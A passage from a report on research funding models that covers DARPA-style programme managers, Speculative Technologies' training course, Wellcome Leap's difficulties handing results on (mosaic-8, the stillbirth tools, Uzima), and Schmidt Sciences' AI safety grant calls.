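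The foundation itself has powers much like Leap's. It can end a grant on 30 days' notice, withhold payments, or redirect the remaining money if it sees too little progress. But six staff are unlikely to notice that a group is failing and say so. The director would notice but might not say so, because they probably recruited the group, may want its members' support in future, and draw on the same grant. A DARPA manager can be blunt more easily, because they are not one of the funded researchers and will leave in a few years.

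### When nobody can write the milestone

Research on algorithmic fairness shows why a funder might accept a weaker director. Suppose that in 2020 a programme manager had offered $50 million to halve the unfairness of sentencing algorithms in three years. Each team would have had to choose a definition of fairness, and improving on one could have meant getting worse on another. At the first go/no-go decision, the manager would have rewarded whichever team had picked the easiest definition. Leap's 1kD programme also left its measure undefined, but psychologists had established tests of executive function to choose from. Nobody had such tests for fairness, and most of the work was deciding what to measure.

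Funding the wrong project also costs less in theoretical work, because theorists mainly need salaries, time and contact with one another. A collaboration that produces nothing loses $8 million over four years, while Leap could lose up to $50 million if FORM's hypothesis fails.

Still, some research can have credible milestones even when nobody knows how it will turn out, though it is convenient for scientists to believe otherwise. The Many Electron Problem collaboration had no known answers to aim at, yet its members produced a common test in little over a year. A manager could have required every group to run its method on the same model and publish the results, including the bad ones, within 18 months. Ganguli's group could commit to publishing a prediction of how a network's error will fall as the network grows, and then training the network. The foundation may be moving this way, since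 Carleton's summary of the current call includes "measurable milestones", while in 2019 the foundation wanted only initial activities and goals by which it could measure success.

The looser form is also poorly suited to urgent problems. Judges were already using COMPAS while theorists were comparing definitions, and the networks that Ganguli's group studied at its launch will be long out of date when its first term ends in 2029. A good principle should still apply to later networks, but an engineer or regulator who needs an answer next year can't rely on a group that has no deadline and no obligation to deliver one.

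A donor could first fund a small collaboration for two or three years to agree on what to measure and test rival ideas against each other, then fund an ARPA-style programme that pays teams to improve the measure. The donor should hire someone other than the collaboration's director to run the programme, because the director's own theory will be one of those competing for the money.

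## Finding and training programme managers: Speculative Technologies

Few people outside DARPA and its imitators have worked as programme managers, so a foundation hiring its first one has few experienced candidates. Speculative Technologies has tried to train more with a course called Brains, which took 32 people in its first two rounds. The organisation now suspects that the real shortage is of something other than programme managers.

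### Why managers are hard to find

Ben Reinhardt, the founder of Speculative Technologies, has a background in robotics. According to Foresight Institute's *Ben Reinhardt*, Reinhardt built "tractor beams" for space robots during a doctorate at Cornell and later helped people in Singapore start companies. In 2020 Reinhardt published an essay on why DARPA works. The economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted it in *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020) as one of the best pieces of the year.

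Reinhardt argues that the whole model depends on the managers. They have to move between an ambitious goal and its technical details with little guidance, and much of their work is building networks of people. Someone who can do this would also make a good hedge fund analyst or first employee at a start-up. A new foundation has to compete with those employers, and in AI with the frontier labs, but unlike DARPA, it can't offer people a way to serve their country.

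The manager also takes on risk that would otherwise fall on the researchers. Reinhardt describes DARPA programmes as "high-risk aggregations of lower-risk projects". If a programme needs all ten of its projects to succeed and each has an 80% chance, each project is fairly safe but the programme has only an 11% chance of success. The manager's job is to choose the ten projects and notice when one no longer fits.

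Academic careers are poor training for devising a research programme. Reinhardt (2021) talked to dozens of researchers while writing a manual for a private ARPA, *How can we enable more science fiction to become reality?* Professors tended to suggest the next experiment in their own speciality. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and scientists who had left academia more often had a precise, ambitious idea that depended on a better simulation or on help from another field. Professors succeed by mastering a speciality, so the scientists with the standing to lead a programme may have the least practice in devising one.

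DARPA teaches its managers on the job. Jinendra Ranka, who contributed a chapter to *The DARPA Model*, arrived with little management experience. Another former manager in the same book learned by taking over two programmes that were about to end, and recalls office directors coaching managers before they pitched to the agency's director. A new foundation has neither experienced office directors nor old programmes to practise on, which is a good argument for a course. But DARPA has done without one by giving able people real authority and letting them learn.

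All of this is informed opinion. Russell (2023), in *How I Stopped Worrying*, calls explanations of DARPA's success, including Reinhardt's, "predictions". Reinhardt also warns that people may see more structure in the process than there is. His essay's best-known figure, that only 5 to 10 of every 100 DARPA programmes produce transformative research, needs some caution too. Reinhardt's manual takes it from Ranka's chapter. At DARPA's size it implies three to six transformative programmes a year, far more than Dugan and Gabriel's seven in six decades, so the two sources must be using different standards of success.

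### From a manual to a nonprofit

Reinhardt's manual proposed an organisation for work that is too close to research for a start-up and needs too much engineering for a university. Managers would design programmes and pay outside teams to carry them out, as at DARPA. Reinhardt calculated that the organisation would need seven programmes for an even chance of at least one success if each had a 10% chance of succeeding, and 14 if each had a 5% chance.

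DARPA's research programmes averaged $12 million a year each between 2018 and 2020, so seven of them would cost $420 million over five years. Even at $2 million a year each, the budget of DARPA's smallest, they would cost $70 million. Reinhardt thought it irresponsible to assume that a private version could work for much less.

The manual acknowledges that this money would be hard to find. Income from patents and spin-off companies would push managers towards work that could make a profit. Donations would leave more freedom, but they would come from a few donors who could withdraw them at will. Reinhardt's ideal was an endowment, but it would have to reach $25 billion to pay out $1 billion a year, which the manual calls "a possibly unreachable goal".

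By April 2023, Speculative Technologies was seeking money to train people. Gitcoin's *Speculative Technologies field strategist cohort* (2023), a crowdfunding entry, describes a plan to mentor a small group for nine months while they identified promising research in particular industries. Brains began the following January as a shorter course with a clearer aim. It was meant to produce leaders for what Speculative Technologies calls "coordinated research programs", which are close to ARPA-style programmes. MIT Proto Ventures' *Coordinated Research Programs* (2025), quoting the organisation's playbook, describes a programme lasting about five years, with a budget of roughly $10 million to $50 million and a single "opinionated" leader who has a lot of control.

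### From a hunch to a two-page plan

Reinhardt's manual gives an example of a hunch a manager might start with. A group of chemists wants to develop a process that works at the level of single molecules, but each candidate takes too long to make for trial and error to work. A computer simulation could narrow the choice, but the chemists don't know how to build one, and simulation builders don't know enough chemistry to make a useful one.

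The manager would first interview experts to learn whether the obstacle is real and why nobody is removing it. The alternative is a workshop that puts five to seven people from different fields in a house for a week. Reinhardt thinks interviews produce a more coherent plan because one person does all the thinking, but they work only if that person already knows which questions to ask. A workshop can make up for gaps in the manager's knowledge, but the group may end up working like a committee.

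The manager then draws up a roadmap, which lists the pieces of work, who could do each and how the pieces depend on one another. In the example, the manager would pay both groups and make them work on the same reactions. Before asking for the full budget, the manager would use a seedling to test the riskiest assumption. One cheap test would be whether the simulation correctly ranks a few reactions the chemists have already measured. Reinhardt admits it is very hard to say in advance what result should convince anyone.

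The last step is the most circular, because researchers hesitate to commit until there is an organisation with money, and an organisation can't honestly announce a programme until it knows who will do the work. DARPA managers get round this by lining up researchers before they launch, which they can do because they can credibly promise that money is coming.

Brains fellows complete the early part of this. Speculative Technologies described the course in a project brief for a University of Pennsylvania student. About 100 people apply each year and 16 start. They learn to design a programme, manage scientific teams and, "especially", pitch to funders and employers. Fellows finish with a two-page proposal and a presentation. The course is part-time and lasts about 15 weeks, which leaves little time to run a seedling, so a funder may well receive a persuasive plan whose riskiest assumption is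 untested.

Five of the 16 fellows dropped out of the first round, which ran from January to April 2024. One of 16 dropped out of the second, which ran from February to May 2025. The brief does not explain why fewer dropped out. Any success rate should count all 32 people who started, not just the 26 who finished.

### Where the fellows went

Some fellows are already experienced when they apply. Speculative Technologies' *Meet the 2025 Brains Fellows* introduces Blake Courter, who had worked in engineering software for three decades, had founded a company, and wanted to build open-source tools for designing machines. If he goes on to run a successful programme, it will be hard to give the course much of the credit, given his experience.

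Another 2025 fellow, Alina Chan, previously a scientific adviser at the Broad Institute, was building an atlas of research that could cause a pandemic, so that governments could track and regulate it. Like AI safety work, her project aimed to prevent a catastrophe that could start in a laboratory. It is unclear whether any Brains fellow has worked on AI safety itself.

ARIA, the British government's ARPA-style agency, sponsored a similar scheme, a six-month residency for people founding focused research organisations, which are temporary nonprofits that each tackle one technical problem. Issues in Science and Technology's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* reports that nearly 100 applied and five teams got in. One team was working on hardware-enabled governance, which usually means building controls into AI chips so that outsiders can check or limit their use.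 ARIA had asked for ideas in several areas, including mathematics for safe AI.

Speculative Technologies judges its success by how many fellows are leading programmes two years after the course, which is a good measure. The first round reached that point in April 2026, but no count appears to be public. The organisation does keep a record of what the first fellows did next, and its brief for the evaluation asked the student to interview at least half of all the fellows and estimate the effect of the course. Speculative Technologies already considered the course a success and planned to show the evaluation to its funders.

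Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors and runs programmes for them, has a rival course with more results to show, the Big if True Science accelerator (BiTS). Several rounds had a funder from the start. Renaissance Philanthropy lists rounds with ARIA, SPRIND (the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation), the Japanese cabinet and Coefficient Giving (a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy). BiTS alumni now run €40 million research challenges on monitoring hormones and on mixtures of microbes. One joined Google DeepMind to start an automated materials laboratory, and others are raising over $20 million between them.

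These figures also come from the organisation that runs the course, but the funder, SPRIND, supports part of the account, saying that past fellows have launched both challenges with it. The 2026 round had up to ten places and ended with fellows pitching to SPRIND, its Swedish counterpart Vinnova and several foundations, which can fund the sort of programme the course teaches fellows to design.

### Four programmes in search of money

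Speculative Technologies also set out to run programmes of its own. On its home page, Speculative Technologies lists four, all in materials and manufacturing:

| Programme | Led by | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon to Chemicals | Quentin Dudley | Use enzymes outside living cells to make chemicals from sugar or carbon dioxide |
| Impossible Fibers | Tim McGee | Make fibres the way living things do, to match materials such as spider silk |
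| Nanomodular Electronics | Michael Filler | Assemble custom electronics from tiny ready-made parts, without a giant chip factory |
| Molecular Additive Manufacturing | Chris Wintersinger | Build materials from blocks a few billionths of a metre across |

The last of these follows from Reinhardt's manual, which named atomically precise manufacturing as one of its first two interests. The other, general-purpose remote-controlled robots, is not on the list.

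The home page describes what the four programmes could make possible but gives no budgets, milestones or results. By the playbook's figures, the programmes would need $40 million to $200 million in total. Even with that money, four programmes with a 10% chance of success each would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one success.

In *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2024*, Speculative Technologies wrote that individual programmes in materials and manufacturing had been harder to fund than it expected, and that working with bureaucracies is "incredibly hard for a new organization". It deserves credit for publishing a yearly list of what it got wrong, which few research funders do, although it put part of the 2024 list behind a paywall.

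Speculative Technologies has also moved away from DARPA's practice of leaving all the research to outside teams. In both 2024 and 2025 it called that approach "severely limiting", and it now wants its own building for ambitious researchers who don't fit elsewhere. Reinhardt partly anticipated this in his 2021 manual, which suggested using outside teams at the start of a programme, when the manager needs rare skills for a short time, and bringing the work in-house once the pieces have to fit together. This is sensible, but a building needs steady funding, and a small organisation can't close one as easily as it can end a contract.

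In late 2026 Speculative Technologies looks more like a school and a source of advice than a private DARPA. It has been building a public library with ARIA on running programmes, and mentoring ARIA's programme managers one to one. Its recent announcements, listed in Reletter's *Spectech Newsletter*, include a new round of Brains, which is still part-time and remote, and the programme's new director, Brent Ridley. Ridley, a materials chemist, has experience as a performer: according to The Org's *Brent Ridley*, he led a research project for the US Department of Energy at the engineering company Otherlab. Reletter puts the newsletter's paying subscribers in the tens, so the organisation must depend on donors for nearly all its funding.

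### Is the shortage of managers or of authority?

Speculative Technologies now doubts the assumption behind training, that more good managers would lead to more good programmes. In *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2025*, under beliefs it had changed or got wrong, it wrote that coordinated research programmes are "bottom-of-the-funnel limited", meaning that enough people and ideas come in but too few programmes come out. It also observed that people rarely want to pay for the high-risk part of high-risk research.

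This is some evidence because it comes from an organisation that offers the other solution. But Speculative Technologies also raises money for research, and fundraisers usually think there is too little money. Others in the field report the same problem. FreakTakes calls raising the money for a focused research organisation a bottleneck that few founders get past, though its author, Gilliam, is promoting a cheaper alternative. American graduates also lost some possible employers in 2025, when the government's ARPA-style agencies went through hiring freezes and heavy staff turnover.

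If money is the limit, a bigger course won't help much. For example, if donors will pay for two new programmes a year, training 32 people instead of 16 would give donors a better choice, but there would still be only two programmes.

Programme managers need authority as well as money, as HSARPA's failure under experienced managers showed. DARPA's managers lost some of their freedom in the 1980s. Good Science Project, an American science policy group, describes how managers in the 1960s and 1970s often approached researchers directly. New rules then made agencies advertise contracts worth more than $10,000 and wait 30 days for bids, so managers with the same training could no longer work in the same way.

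The autism programme at Wellcome Leap suggests the opposite. Holly Baines had money, autonomy and experience, but the programme's premise was weak. A course that taught managers to look for results that would disprove their idea might have helped a great deal there. ARIA, whose managers can bet millions of pounds on new organisations, also saw a use for Speculative Technologies' mentoring. So training seems most useful to people who already have authority.

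Better evidence would not be hard to collect. The simplest test of whether managers are scarce is whether funders with money and a willingness to delegate keep posts open for a year because no candidate is good enough, or fill them quickly from a long list. Funders could also read every Brains proposal and record why they turned it down. A weak plan would be a reason to train people better, while a funder's inability to commit for five years would not. To measure managers' authority, a funder could publish how often they ended or moved a performer's funding and how often their superiors overruled them.

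Speculative Technologies could test whether the course itself works by shortlisting the best 32 of its 100 applicants and choosing 16 of them by lottery. The 16 who weren't chosen would make a fair comparison group, because they would differ from the fellows only by chance. If 10% of the comparison group and 30% of the fellows went on to run programmes, the organisation would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take four years of classes.

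The lottery could also mislead, because if nobody is hiring or funding managers, neither group will get jobs or funding and a good course will look useless. The organisers would have to run it with a funder who had set aside money for some of the designs, as SPRIND's course comes close to doing. A donor entering a new field could do the same on a small scale by paying for a class of ten and promising to fund the best design for three years, with the fellow who wrote it in charge and free to drop teams.

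## What happens to results when a programme ends

A programme manager leaves when the programme ends, so somebody else has to take the results further. A promising blood test still needs a large trial, a manufacturer, a regulator's approval and a health service willing to pay for it, and any of these can cost more than the original research. An adoption gap opens when a result is sound but nobody is ready to use it or pay for the next step.

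### DARPA's customer

DARPA often avoids this gap because its parent, the Defense Department, can pay for research on a new aircraft or navigation system and then order the finished product. The inventors don't have to find a commercial market first.

Foundations rarely have a customer like that. In the 2022 exchange about Wellcome Leap in Issues in Science and Technology, one respondent asked, "What takes the place of Defense Department procurement for other ARPAs?" The respondent had been a chief executive and had worked at Xerox PARC, Sun Microsystems and Google, so it was almost certainly Eric Schmidt. He wondered whether the market would take up the results or they would get stuck in the "valley of death" between the laboratory and the customer.

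Sometimes the market is enough to keep a result in use after a programme ends. Schmidt mentions that Google grew out of a DARPA-funded digital libraries project at Stanford, and the Pentagon didn't have to buy it. But software costs little to copy and seldom needs a regulator's approval. A test for pregnant women in sub-Saharan Africa needs a manufacturer and regulatory approval, and many of the women who would benefit can't pay for it.

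Military purchasing also explains less of DARPA's success in medicine. DARPA approved Wattendorf's mRNA programme around 2010, but the big customer arrived only in 2020, when Operation Warp Speed, the US government's emergency programme for Covid-19 vaccines, promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses from Pfizer and Moderna. Without a pandemic, a buyer might have taken much longer to appear. Bonvillian noted in the same exchange that other countries' ARPAs had trouble getting their prototypes scaled up, so philanthropies aren't the only funders with this problem.

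### Mosaic-8: a funder but no trial

Leap's quickest handover was mosaic-8, the coronavirus vaccine it had supported with a seedling. A coronavirus enters a human cell by gripping it with one part of its spike. Pamela Bjorkman's laboratory attached that part from eight SARS-like viruses to a tiny ball of protein, so that the immune system would recognise what the eight have in common. In monkeys, the vaccine protected against the Delta variant of Covid-19 and the original SARS virus, although neither was among the eight.

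The monkey results came out in July 2022, and on the same day Wellcome Leap (2022) announced that CEPI would provide up to $30 million for phase 1 trials. Leap wrote in its headline that CEPI had "initiated" the trials. It estimated that the faster start could bring full-scale production forward by three or four years.

More than four years later, the trial has no results and does not seem to have begun. PLOS's *A Bumper Month of Clinical Trial News (NextGen Covid Vax Update)* (2026), part of a monthly survey of new Covid vaccines, lists eight vaccines against broader groups of coronaviruses that had reached phase 1 by the end of May, and Mosaic-8 is not among them. In April, Bjorkman's group still described its latest work as a step "toward clinical development".

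The 2022 headline was premature. CEPI's *Broadly Protective Betacoronavirus Portfolio* (2024) explains that the money was also for designing the vaccine, preparing for regulators and running more preclinical tests, all of which had to come before a trial.

Manufacturing appears to have caused much of the delay. PLOS's *Another Intranasal Covid Vaccine Trial & More Good News (Update 25)* reported in early 2025 that the vaccine was complex to make and that finding a manufacturer had taken time. A factory would have to produce nine proteins, the eight virus pieces and the ball that carries them. The CEPI-funded consortium includes manufacturing specialists, among them the company Ingenza and CPI, a British organisation that helps inventors turn prototypes into products. Both had already helped Oxford scientists make a related vaccine in microbes, which lowers the cost.

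Bjorkman's group has since found a simpler design. It joins the eight virus pieces into two chains of four, which reduces the nine components to three. *mRNA delivery of mosaic-8 pan-sarbecovirus RBD vaccines elicits distinct antibody epitope signatures* (Cohen, Keeffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that delivers the two chains as mRNA, so that the body makes the proteins itself. In mice, this version produced antibodies at least as broad as the protein vaccine's and a stronger response from T cells, which kill infected cells. It could be a better vaccine, but the team was testing a new version in mice nearly four years after it had good results in monkeys.

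CEPI was ready to pay, so this was not quite an adoption gap. Leap had funded research that answered whether the vaccine protects monkeys but left open whether anyone could easily make it. Planning a factory before the monkey results would have been premature, but Leap could have paid a manufacturing engineer for a few months during the monkey study to list the obstacles. Work on a simpler design could then have started sooner. DARPA took this approach on a larger scale with mRNA.

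Schmidt's reply mentions another DARPA idea that might have helped, the MOSIS programme, which gave university researchers and start-ups shared access to chip factories that none of them could have afforded alone. A shared plant for small batches of trial-grade vaccine would do the same for laboratories like Bjorkman's. Such a plant would be a sensible investment for a funder that supports many vaccines, though not for a single seedling.

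### In Utero's tests and Medicines360

In January 2026 Wellcome Leap announced a partnership with Medicines360, a nonprofit that develops women's health products, to develop two tools from the In Utero programme. Medicines360 needs money to do this. The tools are the University of Cambridge's blood markers for pregnancy complications and the University of Edinburgh's eye imaging, which is meant to detect conditions that affect blood vessels, such as pre-eclampsia. The imaging uses a camera to view small vessels at the back of the eye without a needle or a scan.

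A nonprofit is a reasonable choice here because Medicines360 plans for wide access from the beginning, while a company would probably start with private clinics in rich countries. Leap says that development typically takes decades and that the partners aim to bring products to market "in years". No regulator had approved the technologies. Leap didn't say how much money either partner was contributing, and the announcement ended with an appeal for more funders, so for now Medicines360's role is closer to raising money than providing it.

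The marker also needs much more development. The Cambridge researchers found their best marker in a research laboratory, but a clinic needs a cheap kit that reliably measures one or a few proteins. The marker predicts complications only moderately well, so developers may need to combine it with other tests before a health service will want it. The next funder must therefore pay for research as well as product development, which makes investors harder to find.

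### Uzima and the road to 2036

In October 2026 Leap and the Gates Foundation announced Uzima, which addresses a later stage. It will try out tools in the health systems of partner countries, which will mostly be poor ones at first. The tools include blood tests, eye imaging, AI-assisted ultrasound, sensors for use during labour, and software that helps health workers interpret warning signs. The programme will start in sub-Saharan Africa, where almost half of the world's stillbirths happen.

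The two organisations have committed $100 million for the first three years. They expect to choose an initial package of tools by early 2027 and to name the first partner country within months. After the three years, they plan to help countries spread whatever has worked. They aim to show within a decade that some countries can halve their stillbirth rates.

Uzima's first phase will cost twice as much as In Utero did, and it will only take the tools as far as validation. Spreading them could easily cost more. Suppose a country has a million pregnancies a year and the tests and extra care cost $20 for each. That country alone would need $20 million a year, or $140 million over the seven years between the end of the first phase and 2036. The Gates Foundation and Leap acknowledge that they will need more money and are asking governments, investors and other philanthropies to join.

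Validation is slow partly because stillbirth is fairly rare, at slightly more than one birth in 150 in the United States. If a package of tools halved that rate, a trial there would need about 7,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tools cut stillbirths by a fifth, which would still be a great success, the trial would need more than 50,000 in each group. A trial that assigns whole clinics to one group or the other, as a test of new routines usually must, needs even more women. Trials can be smaller in countries where stillbirths are more common, which is one more reason to begin there.

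Approval and purchase add more years. Covid-19 vaccines are an imperfect comparison, since a blood test carries less risk than an injection, but their dates are public and funders were in a hurry. According to PLOS, a Japanese-American programme that has moved quickly started its first trial in 2021 and its final-stage trials in 2023, and had not reported results from the final-stage trials by May 2026. Japan approved Kostaive, a longer-lasting mRNA vaccine, in November 2023 but did not start using it until almost a year later. Europe approved it in February 2025 and Britain in January 2026. A developer who wants to reach many countries has to seek approval and buyers repeatedly.

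For stillbirth, the whole path looks roughly like this:

| Date | Step | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2025 | In Utero develops the tools | Leap, $50m |
| January 2026 | Medicines360 takes on the blood tests and eye imaging | Partners still seeking funders |
| Early 2027 | Uzima's first package of tools | Gates Foundation and Leap |
| Late 2026 to late 2029 | Validation with partner countries | Gates Foundation and Leap, $50m each |
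| November 2030 | Wellcome's current funding for Leap ends | – |
| Late 2029 to 2036 | Countries adopt the tools that work | Mostly unknown |
| 2036 | Date for halving stillbirths in selected countries | – |

In Utero's three years cover about a fifth of the 14 years between its launch and the target date for halving stillbirths. The later steps can overlap, and Leap is right to start working with countries before every test is finished. But a three-year programme, however urgent, can do little to speed up a step that begins after it ends.

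On this timeline, whether Leap fulfils Wellcome's promise to deliver in five to ten years what would otherwise take 20 depends on what counts as the breakthrough. Leap discovered a blood marker in about four years, but a fall in the number of babies who die in 2036 would miss the ten-year limit, though it would still take less than 20 years. Wellcome also looks for results that others pick up for further funding or development, but mosaic-8 met that test in July 2022, so passing it is weak evidence that anyone will use a result.

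### HOPE's kidneys

It is unclear whether HOPE's teams have found funding for their next steps. Leap does not appear to have announced a successor for any of them. The Barcelona researchers can presumably go back to ordinary grants. Trestle Biotherapeutics can also raise money from investors, but those investors would have to wait a long time for a return on lab-grown kidney tissue.

HOPE's other goal was better preclinical tests, which should have been easier to hand over because drug companies would be natural customers for lab-grown tissue that predicts drug failures better than animal tests do. But a company would want to know how much better the predictions are, and Leap has not published that figure. HOPE was supposed to measure this anyway, and the result would have been its best way to persuade buyers.

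### Who should pay for the next step?

Leap has begun to take transition more seriously. It has a "transitions" address for outsiders to contact about the products from its January showcase. Two of the board members it appointed in September 2026, six years after it began work, know how to sell medical products. John Young was Pfizer's chief business officer, and Thomas Glanzmann has run companies that make diagnostic tests and dialysis equipment. A new funder could start work on transition earlier, and it has several ways to do so.

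The cheapest option is to involve a likely adopter from the start. Uzima is inviting health ministers to help shape the programme, and In Utero could have used the same advice in 2022. A ministry would have asked what each test would cost, whether a nurse could perform it, and what a clinic should do with the results. On the published figures, the 12-week blood test might flag about a third of all pregnant women, most of them wrongly. Few clinics in poor countries could give all of them extra scans, which is better to know before choosing an accuracy target. The Gates Foundation's heat-stable vaccines ran into trouble because no one had asked a similar question.

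However, adopters understand today's problems and may see no use for something unfamiliar. In 2010, few health officials would have asked for an mRNA vaccine. Ministers also change, so the person who helps design Uzima in 2027 is unlikely to be in office in 2036. Adopters should therefore influence the target but not have a veto over it, and their advice is worth much more if they also contribute money.

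In a purchase commitment, a buyer promises to buy a certain quantity at a certain price if somebody makes a product that meets a specification. Economists call this "demand pull", in contrast to "technology push", which means paying for the research. The developer bears the risk of failure because the buyer pays only for a product that meets the specification.

Suppose a company needs $40 million to finish a blood test and get it approved, and has an even chance of succeeding. To break even on average, it must earn at least $80 million above manufacturing costs if it succeeds. If each test costs $6 to make and sells for $10, the company has to sell 20 million of them. A buyer who guaranteed those sales would have to set aside $200 million, four times the cost of In Utero, but would keep the money if the test failed and receive 20 million tests if it worked.

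Big orders can also lower the price, because suppliers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. William Janeway, an investor who lectures in economics at Cambridge, has long argued that state purchasing helps by "pulling innovative suppliers down the learning curve", in the words of Project Syndicate's *William H. Janeway Says More…* (2023).

A purchase commitment with a poor specification can lead a funder to buy the wrong thing. If the Gates Foundation had promised in 2005 to buy heat-stable vaccines, it might have paid for millions of doses that clinics with refrigerators didn't need. Pregnancy tests carry a similar risk, because a test saves lives only if someone acts on the result. It would be better to pay for each woman who is tested and then receives the right care, though that is harder to verify. The promise also has to be credible. Leap's money runs out in November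 2030, so it can't credibly offer to buy anything in 2034, whereas the Gates Foundation or a government could. Operation Warp Speed's promise was easy to believe because a rich government made it during an emergency.

A funder without $200 million could instead reserve part of its budget for transition. The Moore Foundation does something like this when it plans to "secure and exit" an initiative. The reserve works better if all of a funder's programmes share it, because most of them won't produce anything that needs a large trial. If Leap had held back 20% of the budget of each of its eight older programmes, each programme would have had about $10 million, which might pay for a good pilot study but not for Uzima. A pooled reserve would have held $80 million, enough to cover Leap's half of Uzima and a second, smaller handover.

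Somebody other than the programme manager should decide how to spend the pool, because managers will think their own results deserve it and they are about to leave. The disadvantage of pooling is that each programme does less research, which may leave it without a result to hand over. A funder with a single programme can't pool, so finding a partner may be more practical.

The usual way to continue work after a programme ends is to find follow-on funders, and Leap has found good ones in CEPI and the Gates Foundation. They can bring knowledge as well as money, since CEPI's staff probably understand vaccine trials better than Leap's do. But their priorities change. The Gates Foundation dropped the inhaled measles vaccine after its inventor had made the powder, and CEPI has stopped funding at least one vaccine in its coronavirus portfolio, from Codiak BioSciences. CEPI was probably right, since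 a funder with several candidates ought to drop some, but the dropped team then has to look for money again.

Follow-on money can also disappear from a whole field at once. Fleming, Smith and colleagues mapped public grants for coronavirus vaccines from 2020 to 2025 and found an early surge, a shift towards broadly protective vaccines, and then a steep decline, especially in the United States. The US government cancelled its funding for a mid-stage trial of a vaccine designed for people with weak immune systems, even though the vaccine had outperformed mRNA vaccines in these patients. A programme that starts while its subject is fashionable may well finish after interest has faded. A conditional agreement with a follow-on funder, signed at the start and stating the amount and the required result, would reduce this risk, but few funders will sign one for a result that might never arrive.

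When Leap funds the follow-on work itself, as it partly does in Uzima, the handover is easier, but it is harder to judge the technologies impartially. Leap and the Gates Foundation plan to draw on technologies that each has already supported. A rival test, such as the University of Washington's for pre-eclampsia, should get the same chance to enter the package. An outside panel could compare the candidates on the same blood samples before the choice in early 2027.

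The remaining option is to set up a company to develop the result, as several of the teams at Leap's showcase were doing. A company can raise money from investors, hire people for longer than three years and keep working on a product after the programme manager has gone. It also tends to build what customers will pay for. Maternitec, which came out of In Utero, is building a wearable tracker of a baby's movements that it describes as offering reassurance now and an early warning of distress "in the future". Expectant parents may pay for reassurance long before anyone proves that the tracker prevents stillbirths. Those sales could be a sensible way to fund the early-warning product, or the company may find that reassurance sells well enough without it.

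A company working on a promising result can also fail, and the result may then pass to creditors who have no interest in developing it. VBI Vaccines, which had one of the eight broad coronavirus vaccines to reach human trials, announced its bankruptcy in late 2024, according to PLOS. Leap's contractual right to take over neglected commercial work offers some protection, but Leap would need staff and money to exercise it, perhaps years after the programme has closed.

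Some critics think the money for these remedies should come from the programmes themselves. In their 2023 essay *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA*, John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt argued that the United States already has enough organisations doing research aimed at practical uses and should concentrate on spreading innovations, according to a reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *What the Energy Transition Means for Jobs*. Their argument has some force for stillbirth, because Leap spent $50 million developing new tools before it committed anything on this scale to getting them into clinics. But clinics still lack a good early test for the pregnancies most at risk, and better distribution can't supply one. A donor choosing between starting a new programme and moving an old one's results into use should ask what those results would do if somebody paid for the next step, and what that step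 would cost. For most of Leap's eight older programmes, outsiders can't yet answer either question from the published results.

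## A directed AI safety programme in practice: Schmidt Sciences

Of the six funders, only Schmidt Sciences has a programme devoted to AI safety. Its staff choose the subject, publish a list of questions and pay outside teams, mostly at universities, to work on them. This is more direction than the Simons Foundation gives its collaborations, but much less than a DARPA programme manager gives.

### How the foundation sets its topics

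Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to carry on the science work of Schmidt Futures, their earlier philanthropy. Stuart Feldman, formerly chief scientist at Schmidt Futures, leads it. In *Schmidt Futures*, Feldman (2020) described the older organisation's mandate as taking risks "on people and their ideas", above all on "exceptional talent with limited track records", which put the choice of people ahead of the choice of topic.

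The new foundation keeps some of that outlook but also has people who have worked the other way. Mark Greaves, who heads its AI and computing institute, was once a programme manager at DARPA, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves*. The institute therefore probably chose its looser way of working.

Schmidt Sciences seems to try a subject out before committing to it. In a job advertisement, it lists established programmes alongside "exploratory" ones, which include interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) and communication among AI agents. In 2026 it issued calls for proposals on interpretability and on the safety of interacting agents. It called the interpretability call a pilot that might lead to a much larger investment, and Oregon State University's *2026 AI for Actionable Matter Modelling RFP* describes a materials science pilot that might do the same. These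 pilots are the foundation's closest equivalent to DARPA's seedlings, although an interpretability project can last three years, as long as a whole Wellcome Leap programme.

### AI2050 backs people

The foundation's older AI programme, AI2050, funds individual researchers. It asks them to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and then to work on the problems the world must have solved to get there. In 2024 Schmidt Sciences chose 25 fellows to share up to $12 million over two years, an average of up to $480,000 each. The 2026 group has 28 fellows, 22 of them early in their careers, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

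Some AI2050 fellows work on safety, but many don't. The University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* describes one 2026 project, and the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* describes another, on how AI could reshape human values. AI2050 fellows choose their own problems, whereas applicants to the safety programme have to show that their projects fit the foundation's agenda.

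### Five calls in two years

Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) confirms that the first round funded 27 projects with $10 million, or about $370,000 each. The foundation wanted better ways of testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

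The 27 projects were too varied for any manager to combine into one result, and the foundation didn't plan to. Two were about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the questions later used to test it, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Others dealt with cybersecurity, moral decision-making and the formal verification of software.

The second call, in spring 2025, was about reasoning models. AI companies had previously improved their models mostly by using more data and computing power in training. Reasoning models also use more computing power while answering, and write out intermediate steps called a chain of thought. A supervisor can read those steps for signs of trouble, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

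Schmidt Sciences asked applicants to its 2025 call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*, to name the most critical safety challenge or opportunity that this paradigm had created and explain how they would address it. At DARPA, the programme manager would have chosen the challenge. Applicants had 48 days to submit 500 words, and the foundation invited some to write full proposals. It judged these partly on novelty, the applicant's track record and the chance that the work would "truly move the needle". It wanted teams to start between July and September 2025, about four to six months after it launched the call, which is not much slower than Leap.

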